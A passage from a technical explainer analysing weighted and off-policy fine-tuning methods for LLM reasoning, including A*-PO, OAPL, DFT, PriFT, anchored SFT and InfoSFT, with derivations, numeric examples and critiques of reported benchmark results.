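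A*-PO and OAPL are two methods that use the least-squares loss and try to set τ to zero. Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced A*-PO in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026) adapted it to samples from an older policy in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, and called the result OAPL. Both estimate the baseline β · log Z from a group of G completions as

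V̂ = β · log((1/G) · Σ_i exp(r_i/β)).

This is exact with an unlimited group, and the target is the Boltzmann policy. Sakhi and colleagues show that small groups make τ negative in OAPL. Within each group, exp((r − V̂)/β) averages exactly 1. But the same completion can occur in many groups, and the loss fits its average advantage over them. The exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponentials, so the overall mean falls below 1 and τ must be negative to compensate.

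Suppose the pass rate is 10%, β = 0.1 and the groups have four completions. The average A/β is then 1.19 for a correct completion and −2.35 for a wrong one, and the mean of exp(A/β) is 0.41 instead of 1. The fitted policy passes 91% of the time.

That is less often than the Boltzmann target's 99.96%, even though Sakhi and colleagues describe negative τ as more aggressive than the exponential target. Their exponential target uses the *averaged* advantage and would pass 79% of the time here. Averaging weakens the signal because a wrong completion has zero advantage whenever the other three in its group are also wrong, which happens 73% of the time. Negative τ therefore doesn't always produce a more extreme policy than the intended one.

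In practice, both methods use a high temperature to calculate V̂ and a low one for the penalty. A*-PO uses 0.5 and 0.001, and OAPL uses 1 and 0.001. Brantley and colleagues explain that the high temperature gives smoother estimates of the baseline, while the low one lets the policy move further from the reference to earn more reward.

Sakhi and colleagues add another explanation. As the temperature in V̂ rises, V̂ approaches the group's mean reward, and a mean baseline makes τ positive. For a group with one correct completion out of four, V̂ is 0.9986 at a temperature of 0.001, so the correct completion has an advantage of 0.0014 and each wrong one has −0.9986. Almost all the training signal makes wrong completions less likely. At a temperature of 1, V̂ is 0.36 and the advantages are 0.64 and −0.36.

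This explanation fits OAPL better than A*-PO. A*-PO estimates V̂ from a separate set of reference samples. This estimate is too low on average, which would push τ up rather than down. A*-PO also trains on fresh samples from the current policy, so the formula for a fixed sampler does not apply.

A*-PO and OAPL both did well in their original tests. On competition mathematics with a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, A*-PO scored 76.2% on MATH500, compared with 73.2% for GRPO, and its final KL divergence from the reference was less than half of GRPO's. Ritter and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with OAPL, refreshing the sampler every 50 steps, and it beat GRPO on three sets of competition problems. For programming, they used only two rounds of stored samples, with about 400 updates in the first. The model matched DeepCoder, which was trained with a variant of GRPO,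 after about 200,000 completions, compared with 650,000 for DeepCoder.

### Choosing the baseline directly

Sakhi and colleagues propose replacing the two temperatures with a simpler advantage:

A = r − r̄ + β,

where r̄ is the group's mean reward. The mean advantage is then β. Since τ equals the mean advantage divided by β, plus a KL divergence that cannot be negative, τ is always at least 1. The last row of the table above shows the cost. For a given β, the target moves less far from the old policy and earns less reward in each round, so the trainer must lower β or refresh the samples more often to make the same progress.

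Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, keep the Boltzmann target without estimating Z. They subtract the group mean of the penalised reward, r − β · log(π/π_ref), instead of the mean reward. At the Boltzmann target, the penalised reward is the same for every completion, so every weight is zero and training stops there. They prove that, without importance weights, no other baseline that depends only on the prompt preserves the KL-regularised optimum.

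They also study what happens if the trainer lowers this baseline by a constant δ, and show that it adds δ times ordinary fine-tuning on the stored samples. If the sampler is also the reference, setting the update to zero gives

log ρ + (δ/β) · ρ = r/β + constant.

This is the Lambert condition again, but with τ = δ/β. The trainer can therefore choose τ exactly, and the strength of the χ² penalty, δ/2, no longer depends on the prompt. With δ = β, τ is 1 on every prompt. Lowering the baseline also means that a performance guarantee requires the data to cover only the policy that the trainer wants to match, rather than every policy that the model might learn. However, the proof also makes a strong assumption about which policies the model can represent.

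### The experiment on stability

Sakhi and colleagues tested the shifted-mean baseline by training Qwen3-8B on DeepScaleR, a set of mathematics problems. They used groups of four completions of at most 4,096 tokens each and measured average accuracy on a mixture of four mathematics benchmarks. They also tracked the entropy of the model's outputs, since a sharp fall means the outputs have become less varied.

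With samples up to 32 steps old, the shifted mean was stable at β = 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, while OAPL lost entropy and accuracy when β was small. A second comparison varied the age of the samples, with lags of 32, 128 and 256 steps. The shifted mean reached higher accuracy than OAPL and kept its entropy reasonably steady. OAPL's entropy either collapsed or grew erratically, depending on the lag, and its accuracy suffered.

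This is good evidence that the single-temperature loss is fragile, but nobody recommends using OAPL with a single temperature. The comparison used the same β for OAPL's baseline and penalty, whereas Ritter and colleagues used temperatures of 1 and 0.001 and reported stable training with the sampler 100 steps behind. So the experiment doesn't show that the shifted mean improves on OAPL as people use it.

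The experiment also can't separate the effect of the shift from that of the mean. At β = 0.001, the proposed advantage differs from r − r̄ by only 0.001, so it is almost the same as the Kimi baseline, which Sakhi and colleagues did not test separately. The sign of τ may not be the main cause of OAPL's collapse. With groups of four and β = 0.001, the single-temperature loss gives a lone correct answer almost no weight, while its target policy makes each failure e^999 times less likely. That imbalance could destabilise a network before it gets close to the target. One run with the plain mean baseline and another with the two temperatures would help distinguish these explanations.

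## What happens when weights are recomputed during training

According to Shu and colleagues, the sampler and the weights determine the fitted policy before optimisation begins. This is true only if the weights don't depend on the model being trained. Several recent methods keep the stored completions fixed but recompute the weights from the current model, so the target q · w changes with every update.

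These methods treat each weight as a constant when they calculate a gradient, so a single step looks like ordinary weighted fine-tuning. To find where a whole run leads, write the weight as a function f of the probability π(y) that the model gives a completion. Because ∇log π = ∇π/π, the update direction is

Σ_y q(y) · f(π(y)) · ∇log π(y) = ∇ Σ_y q(y) · F(π(y)), where F′(p) = f(p)/p.

With a constant weight of 1, F is the logarithm and the best policy is the sampler. With f(p) = p, F(p) is also p, and the best policy is very different from the sampler.

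### Importance weights and a tighter bound

Refit's guarantee of improvement relies on the inequality x ≥ 1 + log x, which holds because the logarithm never rises above its tangent at x = 1. Refit applies it to the ratio of the trained policy to the logging policy, so the bound loosens as the two move apart. Qin and Springenberg compare the policy with a recent copy of itself, π_old, instead. Let q be the sampler before anyone deletes the failures. If q covers everything the policy can write, the expected reward is

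J(π) = Σ_y q · (π_old/q) · (π/π_old) · r.

Applying the inequality to x = π/π_old gives

J(π) ≥ Σ_y q · (π_old/q) · r · [1 + log(π/π_old)].

Training can change only the weighted log-likelihood on the right, which has weights r · π_old/q. The two sides are equal when π = π_old. If the trainer refreshes the copy at every step, the gradient becomes

Σ_y q · (π/q) · r · ∇log π = Σ_y π · r · ∇log π,

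which is the expected gradient of REINFORCE. The first sum includes only completions with q > 0, so a completion that the sampler cannot produce counts as if its reward were zero, even if it is correct.

Qin and Springenberg illustrate the benefit with a choice between two arms. The left arm gives a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, while the right arm always gives 1. The sampler pulls each equally often. Deleting the failures removes half of the left pulls, so the remaining data has two right pulls for every left one. Fine-tuning on it produces a policy that picks the right arm two thirds of the time and earns an average reward of 2/3 + 1/3 · 1/2 = 5/6. More data would not help, because a successful left pull gives the same reward as a right pull.

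Importance weights fix this gradually. If the model fully fits its weighted target before each refresh, the odds of picking the right arm double each time, so the probability of picking it rises from 2/3 to 4/5 to 8/9. After k rounds the policy is proportional to q · r^k, where r is the arm's average reward. Since r^k = exp(k · log r), this is the Boltzmann target for a reward of log r at β = 1/k. Recomputing the weights therefore has the same effect as lowering the temperature throughout training. In the limit the policy always picks the right arm, which is optimal here, though Qin and Springenberg warn that collapsing onto one action can be harmful elsewhere.

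The denominator of the weight must be the sampler's probability *before* filtering. Dividing by the probabilities in the filtered file, 1/3 and 2/3, would make the product of frequency and weight equal to π. The gradient would then be Σ π · ∇log π, which is always zero, so the model would learn nothing. The information about failures comes entirely from the difference between the filtered and unfiltered frequencies.

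The example also depends on random rewards. If a deterministic verifier gives each completion either 0 or 1, then r^k = r, and filtering already fits a policy that never fails. Importance weighting helps more when the grader is noisy or the outcome depends on a tool.

### The AIME result and its missing denominator

For their main experiment, Qin and Springenberg fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on S1.1K, a curated set of 1,000 reasoning traces. In July 2025 they reported a score of 66.7% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, compared with 56.7% for ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. That is 20 correct answers instead of 17, and the standard error of each score is about 9 percentage points. Most of the baseline scores came from earlier papers. On MATH500 the scores were 94.8% and 94.4%, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, they were 64.1% and 60.6%.

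Qin and Springenberg say that the traces came from Google's Gemini Flash, whose probabilities they could not obtain. The derivation requires the denominator to be Gemini's own distribution before curation, but they used the starting model's probabilities, after finding that several models of that size gave the traces similar total log-probabilities. Let g be the distribution of the curated traces and π_start the starting model. With full weights, the product of sampler and weight is then g · π/π_start. The weights all equal 1 at the start, so training begins as ordinary fine-tuning on Gemini's traces. After that, the update is a policy gradient for a reward of g/π_start, which is how many times more likely a trace is in the curated data than under the starting model.

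This reward can rank two correct solutions in an arbitrary order. Suppose the curated traces use solution A 60% of the time and solution B 40% of the time, while the starting model writes them with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1. The implied reward is 2 for A and 4 for B. With full weights, training would eventually favour B alone, although A is more common in the data.

Qin and Springenberg smoothed the weights heavily, but it is unclear how strong the weighting was. Their formula limits each token's log-ratio to between 0.2 and 1.8, multiplies it by 0.1, sums the results and takes the exponential. Read literally, this means every token adds at least 0.02 to the sum, so at the start of training a trace that is 1,000 tokens longer would have e^20 times the weight. The formula may not match the code, because a range centred on 1 suits a ratio better than its logarithm.

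Their tests on simulated robots follow the derivation more closely, because they estimated the sampler by fitting a model to all the unfiltered data. Adding importance weights to the same method raised the score from 66 to 76 on one of six locomotion datasets and changed it by less than two points on the other five.

### Weighting each token by its own probability

Like *GFT*, *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) rewrites fine-tuning as a policy gradient that weights each demonstration by 1/π, where π is the model's probability of producing that demonstration. Wu, Zhou and colleagues blame this weight for unstable training and poor generalisation, because it is huge when π is small. Their method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), cancels the weight by multiplying the loss by π. The probability of a long completion is too small for stable arithmetic, so they apply the correction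 to each token separately.

Consider the tokens that follow a given prefix in the data, and let d(v) be the share that are token v. The DFT update is

Σ_v d(v) · π(v) · ∇log π(v) = ∇ Σ_v d(v) · π(v).

DFT therefore maximises the average data frequency of the tokens that the model would write. This average is linear in π, so the optimum puts all the probability on the most common token in the data. In reinforcement-learning terms, each token's reward is its frequency in the dataset, d. Full importance weights would be π/d, so data frequency times weight would equal π, but DFT omits the division by d and the product is d · π.

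Wu and colleagues describe the implied reward as 1 for every demonstration. This is correct if each prompt has one demonstration and the model can treat every prefix separately. Then d is 1 for the observed token and 0 for the rest, and DFT has the same optimum as ordinary fine-tuning. The optima differ when several continuations follow the same prefix, or when the model treats similar prefixes alike, so that their continuations compete for probability.

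Choosing the most common token at each step doesn't always produce the most common completion. Suppose 40% of solutions are identical, while the other 60% begin with a different token and then split into three versions, which make up 25%, 20% and 15% of all solutions. DFT's optimal policy begins with the second group's token and always produces the 25% version, although the 40% version is more common. Here too, token-level weights define a different target from whole-completion weights.

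### How the target sharpens over time

Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning*, reached the same conclusion by following the moving target. Holding the weights fixed for one round, the best next policy is proportional to d · π. Repeating this k times from the starting model gives

π_k(v) ∝ π_start(v) · d(v)^k.

They prove that this converges to the most common token if there is no tie and the starting model gives that token some probability. The proof assumes that the model fits each target completely before the weights change, so a round is not a gradient step. The gradient identity gives the same optimum without that assumption.

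The formula also gives the policy after each round. The next table uses a prefix where the data favour token A but the starting model favours B.

| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data frequencies, fitted by ordinary fine-tuning | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Starting model | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| DFT after 1 round | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.21 |
| DFT after 3 rounds | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| DFT after 5 rounds | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
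| DFT in the limit | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At first, DFT slightly increases the probability of the starting model's most likely output, and the most common output in the data overtakes it only later. A short run can therefore reinforce the starting model's most likely output even when another is more common in the data. The formula is the Boltzmann target for a reward of log d at β = 1/k, with the starting model as the reference, so DFT also lowers the temperature as it trains.

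Weights that depend on the current model don't always cause collapse. The result is less extreme when the weight depends less strongly on the probability, as with π^a for a between 0 and 1. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the optimal policy is then proportional to d^(1/(1−a)). For a = 0.5, A ends with a probability of 0.66.

### What the sharpening does to benchmark scores

Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 mathematical solutions and tested them on five benchmarks. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy was 21.3% before training, 23.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 37.2% after DFT. On AIME 2024, ordinary fine-tuning reduced accuracy from 6.7% to 2.5%, while DFT raised it to 8.6%.

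The original DFT evaluation used a decoding temperature of 1, which favours sharper policies because less concentrated ones draw improbable tokens more often and so make more mistakes. Hu and colleagues tested the same starting model on the same benchmarks at a temperature of 0.7 with top-p sampling at 0.8. The untrained model scored 33.7%, ordinary fine-tuning 33.9% and DFT 35.9%. DFT's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning fell from 13.5 points to 2. This isn't a controlled comparison, since Hu and colleagues trained on only 10,000 solutions and used a lower learning rate. But the untrained model scored 12 points higher than in the original evaluation, so changing the decoding settings may provide much of DFT's original improvement.

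DFT's drawback appears when the model gets several attempts at each problem. In tests by Hu and colleagues, the model got at least one of eight answers right on 61% of problems before fine-tuning, 58% after ordinary fine-tuning and 50% after DFT.

*PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trade-off after training on 100,000 examples. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, DFT raised average accuracy from 23.5% to 35.9% but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts from 55.5% to 53.9%. Continuing with online reinforcement learning on Qwen3-8B-Base raised average accuracy by 19.5 points from the ordinary checkpoint, to 42.7%, but by only 3.3 points from the DFT checkpoint, to 39.6%.

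### Freezing the weights

PriFT keeps DFT's weighting rule but takes the probabilities from the starting model and never updates them. The weights are then fixed, so by the usual rule the target for each token is proportional to d · π_start. In the table, this target is the policy after one round of DFT, with probabilities of 0.17, 0.62 and 0.21. The trainer can calculate all the weights in a single pass before training.

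On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this change raised average accuracy from 35.9% to 39.7% and the share of problems solved in 16 attempts from 53.9% to 68.6%. Since only the source of the weights differs, the gains are good evidence against updating them in this setting.

Wang and colleagues also measured how the weights change under DFT in a model trained on medical questions. They sorted tokens into five groups by initial probability. The most probable groups quickly approached a probability of 1, while the least probable fell towards 0. This matches the early rounds in the table, where the starting model's preferences matter most.

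Wang and colleagues also trained reference models with DFT, froze them and used their probabilities as weights to train a fresh copy of the starting model. A reference trained on as few as 2,000 examples worked much worse than the original model. The product rule suggests one reason. After k rounds of DFT, a reference's probabilities are proportional to π_start · d^k, so using them as weights gives a target proportional to π_start · d^(k+1). This target is already sharp, even though freezing the reference stops the weights from changing.

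Hu and colleagues also use fixed weights, but put the correct answer in the frozen model's prompt when calculating them. The model being trained never sees this hint. Let h be the prompt and the tokens so far, and c the answer. By Bayes' rule, the weight on token v is

π_start(v|h, c) = π_start(v|h) · P(c|h, v) / P(c|h).

The last ratio is above 1 if writing v makes the correct answer more likely. It resembles G(ha)/G(h) in the token-level Boltzmann target, which at low temperatures compares the reference policy's chances of success with and without the token. If the two ratios were equal, the weights alone would match the low-temperature Boltzmann target, but the fitted policy would still differ from it because the product also includes d. A language model's response to a hint also may not agree with Bayes' rule applied to its predictions without the hint.

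The hint raised average accuracy on Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 42.7%, from 38.7% with PriFT. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the basic hinted method scored 47.8%, slightly below PriFT's 48.6%. A variant that trains only on tokens whose weights are above their solution's average reached 49.7%, but it changes the weighting rule as well as the source of the probabilities.

Hu and colleagues also compared frozen and updated versions of the hinted weights on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Freezing the weights raised average accuracy from 29.8% to 32.9%, but raised the share of problems solved in eight attempts by less than a point. On Minerva Math, one of the five benchmarks, that share fell from 51% to 40%. So the case for freezing is weaker here than in the PriFT experiment.

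### Anchoring a moving target

Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, keep DFT's changing weights but add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. They point out that nothing in DFT limits this drift. They explain DFT with the bound that Qin and Springenberg use, replacing π_old with a distribution proportional to the data distribution times the current model. They prove that this makes the bound tighter than the one for ordinary fine-tuning whenever the model gives the demonstrations different probabilities. However, the reward in this bound is again 1 for copying a demonstration and 0 otherwise, so a tighter bound doesn't show that DFT improves performance on an independent verifier.

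Their loss is

L = L_DFT + λ · D(π_start‖π),

averaged over the prefixes in the data. At one prefix, the best policy maximises Σ d · π + λ · Σ π_start · log π. With a Lagrange multiplier μ for the sum of the probabilities, the solution is

π(v) = λ · π_start(v) / (μ − d(v)).

Every token the starting model can produce keeps some probability. With λ = 0.1, the three tokens in the earlier example end with probabilities of 0.63, 0.28 and 0.09 instead of 1, 0 and 0. This result differs from the Boltzmann target because the penalty is the forward KL rather than the reverse KL. Zhu and colleagues tried both and got better results with the forward KL.

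They tested the method by training LLaMA-2-7B on multiple-choice medical questions and averaging accuracy over three medical benchmarks.

| Training examples | Ordinary fine-tuning | DFT | Anchored fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 33.4% | 29.2% | 42.0% |
| 30,000 | 36.0% | 33.1% | 42.0% |
| 100,000 | 35.7% | 38.1% | 40.0% |

The untrained model scored 31.4%, so DFT made it worse at the smallest scale. A second table lists DFT's score there as only 26.0%, close to chance on four-option questions. Zhu and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy, but both figures are below the untrained model's. DFT overtook ordinary fine-tuning with 100,000 examples, so its instability depends on the amount of data as well as the subject.

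The penalty alone doesn't explain the gain. Adding it to ordinary fine-tuning gave 31.0% with 10,000 examples, while DFT without it gave 29.2%. Only the combination of DFT and the penalty did well, and the bound doesn't predict such a large interaction. Importance-weighted fine-tuning scored 33.0% in the same setting and took 8.3 hours, compared with about half an hour for ordinary fine-tuning and 39 minutes for the anchored method. Anchoring also raised memory use from 39 to 88 gigabytes, although a version that trains a small set of added parameters needed only 41 gigabytes and scored 39.5%.

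Anchoring mattered less in mathematics. With 100,000 examples, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 30.5% with anchoring and 26.0% with DFT alone, but with 30,000 examples DFT alone was slightly ahead, at 27.7% to 27.2%. DFT may be less harmful in mathematics because the starting model already gives useful continuations a reasonable probability. For unfamiliar medical facts, the correct token may start with a low probability and so receive almost no training.

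### Is token reweighting reinforcement learning?

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, accept that the gradient at each token can be written as an average over the model's own next-token choices. But the preceding tokens still come from the demonstration, so the model never trains on text that follows its own mistakes, unlike in online reinforcement learning.

Li and colleagues also show that a nonnegative weight can never directly push the observed token's score down. If a demonstration contains an error, weighting can weaken the lesson but not reverse it. (Updates at other positions can still lower the token's probability, because all positions share parameters.)

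Their own method, SCALE, supports the view that much of DFT's benefit comes from sharpening. It first fine-tunes the model as usual and freezes the result. It then learns how strongly to apply the fine-tuning changes to each token, solely to make the next-token predictions less uncertain. This second stage uses no verifier or reward and doesn't train the model to predict the demonstrated tokens, but SCALE still beat DFT by an average of 6.1 percentage points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 1.9 for Qwen3-4B-Base. Gains of this size therefore don't require a policy gradient for correct answers, although DFT's own gains may have a different cause.

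Xie and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't use reinforcement learning. The target they derive for token weights is split between the observed token and the model's current predictions, and the share on the current predictions contributes no gradient. If the model gives the observed token a probability of 0.01, DFT's weight is 0.01 and the current predictions get the other 99% of the target. The weight is equally small whether the token is a mistake in the data or something new the model should learn. A KL anchor replaces the model's current predictions with the starting model's, which do contribute a gradient. For the anchored method with λ = 0.05, their formula puts 0.01/0.06, or 17%, of the target on the observed token and 83% on the starting model's predictions.

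Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *InfoSFT*, keep the reinforcement-learning notation but dispute the conclusion that the implied reward should be 1. They look for the weights that bring the model closest to the distribution behind the demonstrations for a given KL divergence from the starting model. The ideal weight is proportional to

π · [logit(p*) − logit(π)],

where logit(p) = log(p/(1−p)) and p* is the token's probability under the expert who wrote the demonstrations. This weight falls to zero when the model matches the expert, so it doesn't drive the model towards a single token. Since p* is unknown, InfoSFT replaces it with a constant, 0.93, and sets negative weights to zero.

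The following table shows how strongly one observed token raises its own logit under each rule. This push equals the weight times 1 − π.

| Current probability | Ordinary fine-tuning | DFT | InfoSFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |

DFT gives almost no weight to tokens to which the model assigns low probability, while InfoSFT gives them about seven times as much weight and stops reinforcing tokens whose probability is above 0.93. Replacing p* with a constant changes the optimum. In the earlier example with data frequencies of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, InfoSFT's weights lead to probabilities of 0.63, 0.30 and 0.07. This distribution is sharper than the data but far less sharp than DFT's, which puts all the probability on one token. Sabbaghi and colleagues report that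 InfoSFT outperformed both ordinary fine-tuning and DFT in mathematics on all three models they tested.

Recomputed weights can also depend on the prompt alone. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) trains on expert solutions and weights each by 1 minus the model's current pass rate on that problem. The pass rate is estimated from two fresh completions, which are graded but not trained on. All solutions to a problem get the same weight, so the weight cancels out of the induced policy for that problem and affects only how much the problem counts. But as the pass rate approaches 1, the weight approaches 0, and training on that problem fades even if the model's correct solutions look nothing like the expert's. The model can therefore keep its own way of solving the problem, which ordinary fine-tuning would eventually replace with the expert's.

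Wen and colleagues derive this weight from the advantage of a correct answer in reinforcement learning, but acknowledge that replacing the model's samples with expert solutions makes it a surrogate rather than an exact equivalent. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, fine-tuning with this weight scored 57.4% on MATH-500, compared with 52.2% for ordinary fine-tuning and 59.4% for GRPO. On the 0.6-billion-parameter model, weighted and ordinary fine-tuning both scored 24.2%, while GRPO reached 36.2%. The weighted method beat GRPO on some competition problems, and Wen and colleagues recommend it when only a few fresh samples are practical to generate, not as a general replacement for reinforcement learning.

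## What a finite set of stored samples can recover, and what resampling adds

With unlimited data and the right weights, weighted fine-tuning fits the Boltzmann target π*. A real dataset might hold only 16 completions per prompt, and on a hard prompt all 16 may be wrong.

### The coverage loss

Let S be the set of completions in the file for one prompt. The coverage is π*(S), the target's total probability on those completions. If a policy Q writes only completions in S, the value identity puts its loss against π* at β · D(Q‖π*). Dividing the target's probabilities on S by π*(S) gives a restricted target, π*_S, and the divergence splits into two terms:

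D(Q‖π*) = D(Q‖π*_S) + log(1/π*(S)).

Only D(Q‖π*_S) depends on Q, and it is zero when Q equals the restricted target. Even the best policy on S therefore loses

β · log(1/π*(S)).

Shu and colleagues derive this coverage loss and point out that no optimiser can reduce it, even with perfect weights.

Suppose the reference policy solves a prompt 1% of the time and, for now, that all correct completions count as one completion and all wrong ones as another. A target that passes 90% of the time has odds of 9, compared with 1/99 for the reference. The weights must multiply the odds by 891, so β = 1/log 891, or about 0.147. The probability that 16 samples contain no correct completion is 0.99^16, or about 85%. When that happens, S holds only the wrong completion, so the coverage is 0.1 and the coverage loss is 0.147 · log 10 = 0.34. The target also scores about 0.34 on the KL-regularised objective,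 and the untrained reference scores 0.01, so missing the correct completion removes the whole benefit of training on this prompt.

Storing more samples lowers the chance that a prompt has no successful sample, but slowly. If each sample has a 1% chance of success, a prompt needs 299 samples for a 95% chance of at least one success. For a 95% chance that 1,000 such prompts all have at least one, each prompt needs about 980 samples, or nearly a million in total.

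### The effective sample size

Even a file that contains successes may give a noisy estimate of the target. In the example, scaling the weights to a mean of 1 gives each correct completion a weight of 90 and each wrong one a weight of 0.1, so a few samples dominate the loss. The effective sample size measures this. It is the number of equally weighted samples that would give the same precision, and the usual estimate is (Σw)²/Σw². For N reference samples with a mean weight of 1, this approaches N divided by

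Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · w(x,y)² = 1 + χ²(π*‖π_ref),

where χ² is the variance of the weights under the reference policy. With two completions, the factor is 0.9²/0.01 + 0.1²/0.99, or about 81. A file of 10,000 samples then has an effective size of 123, not far from the 100 successes it typically contains. A file of 16 has an effective size of about 0.2.

Raising β means the target takes fewer samples to estimate but has a lower success rate, as the table shows for the same prompt. The chance that none of 16 samples succeeds is 85% in every row, because the samples come from the reference policy, which doesn't depend on β.

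| β | Target's pass rate | Coverage loss if the file has no success | Variance factor, 1 + χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.03 | 1.03 |
| 0.3 | 22% | 0.07 | 5.5 |
| 0.147 | 90% | 0.34 | 81 |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 0.54 | 99 |

Shu and colleagues prove that this trade-off is unavoidable with a 0/1 verifier. If the reference passes with probability p and the target passes with probability at least 1 − η, the variance factor is at least (1 − η)²/p. So when success is rare under the reference, estimating a target that nearly always succeeds takes many reference samples.

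Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) give an alternative to the variance factor. In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, they prove that under fairly general conditions, the necessary and sufficient number of samples is about exp(D(π*‖π_ref)). This is 46 in the example and, like the variance factor, approaches 1/p = 100 as β falls. According to *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016), the χ² version applies when the squared weights have a finite mean, which bounded rewards guarantee. Other algorithms also need enough data. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) gives upper and lower bounds, matching up to logarithmic factors, on the data needed to learn a KL-regularised policy from logs. These bounds apply to problems where learning about one option reveals nothing about the others.

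### Why more epochs don't help

Weighted fine-tuning moves the model toward the weighted distribution of the stored samples, and more passes through the file only bring it closer to that distribution. If the file has one success and 15 failures, the success gets 891/906 of the weight, so the fitted policy passes 98% of the time instead of 90%. If the file has no success, all the weights are equal, so training is ordinary fine-tuning on wrong answers, and a policy that fits the file perfectly never passes. Averaged over all the files the reference might produce, the fitted pass rate is about 15%.

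More epochs help a model that hasn't yet fitted its stored samples. Shu and colleagues separate this optimisation error from sampling error in their general bound because the two have different remedies. A trainer can count the successes for each prompt before training. If many prompts have none, it makes more sense to use the computing budget for new samples than for more epochs.

### What clipping costs

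Trainers often cap large weights to reduce noise. Shu and colleagues work out the best way to do this when the weights must average 1 and none may exceed a cap c. Their solution is to multiply all the weights by a common factor and then reduce any that exceed c to c, choosing the factor so that the resulting mean is 1.

In the example, a cap of 10 reduces the correct completion's weight from 90 to 10. The fitted policy then passes 0.01 · 10 = 10% of the time, and the variance factor drops from 81 to 1.8. But the policy falls 0.26 short of π*, most of the gain available from training. With a cap of 50, the policy passes half the time, the variance factor is 25 and the shortfall is 0.08.

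With only two reward values, the cap has the same effect as a higher temperature β. A cap of 10 fits exactly the same policy as β = 0.42, so a trainer who clips this heavily could just as well raise β and report its value. With graded rewards, a cap also removes differences among the completions that reach it, which changing the temperature would not do.

### How a network escapes the strict bound

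The coverage loss applies to a policy that can produce only the stored completions, and no neural network is restricted in that way. The example avoided this issue by treating all wrong answers as one completion. The loss is far larger when each distinct text counts as a separate completion. If the reference gives a typical 2,000-token solution a probability of e^−200, then 16 different solutions have almost no coverage, and at β = 0.147 the loss is about 29, on a reward scale from 0 to 1. This is the loss for a model that can produce only those 16 texts, whereas a useful model has to generalise from them, even on the same prompt. Shu and colleagues therefore include the coverage loss in their error bound only for models limited to the stored completions.

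The model can improve on a prompt with no stored success only by generalising from other prompts. If training leaves its behaviour on this prompt unchanged, it keeps its 1% pass rate and loses 0.33 against the target.

Suppose 1,000 prompts all call for the same method, which the reference policy uses 1% of the time, and the network treats the prompts alike. With 16 samples per prompt, the file has about 160 successes, spread over roughly 150 prompts. The weight exp(r/β) is 891 for each success and 1 for each failure, so the successes have a total weight of 142,560 and the failures 15,840. The fitted policy therefore uses the method 90% of the time on every prompt, which is exactly the target, even though 85% of the prompts have no success in the file.

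This result depends on weighting the samples with the true Z, which is 9.9. BOLT would instead estimate each prompt's Z from the same 16 samples. On a prompt without a success, the estimate is 1, so the failures get about ten times the weight they should. On a prompt with one success, the estimate is 57, so the success gets a weight of 16 instead of 90. With these estimates, the network in this example would learn to use the method only 15% of the time.

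Errors in estimating Z change how much a prompt counts but not its target, so Shu and colleagues treat them as relatively harmless. But the errors matter a great deal when prompts share parameters, because the estimate is low precisely where the stored samples have missed the successes. Not dividing by Z fixes the problem here, but then prompts with higher pass rates count for more in training.

In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) study sharing in a simple model, where training adjusts one set of weights on fixed features of the prompt and completion. They measure the quality of the starting model by the average of 1/p over prompts, where p is its probability of writing a best response. They note that earlier work proved that fine-tuning on filtered samples from the starting model can reach a near-optimal policy, with a number of samples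 that depends on this average. In theory, then, static training can work if the starting model has a reasonable chance of writing a best response.

### Repeated rounds lower the temperature

Resampling changes the sampler. After the first fit, the trained model writes a new file and also becomes the reference for the next fit. If every round fits its target exactly, then

π_{k+1} ∝ π_k · exp(r/β), and so π_K ∝ π_0 · exp(K · r/β).

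Each round maximises expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the previous round's policy, so K rounds at temperature β lead to the same policy as one fit at β/K. The policy can therefore move a long way in small steps. Researchers call this procedure policy mirror descent.

In the 1% example, four rounds at β = 0.589 reach the same target as one fit at β = 0.147. Each round multiplies the odds of passing by about 5.5.

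| Round | Pass rate before | Pass rate after | Variance factor | Chance that 16 samples contain no success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 1.2 | 85% |
| 2 | 5% | 23% | 1.6 | 42% |
| 3 | 23% | 62% | 1.9 | 1.5% |
| 4 | 62% | 90% | 1.3 | below 0.001% |

No round has a variance factor above 2, compared with 81 for a single fit. The first row's factor is low because the first target passes only 5% of the time, so most of what we have to estimate from the file is how the policy fails. Despite the low factor, there is an 85% chance that the file contains no successes.

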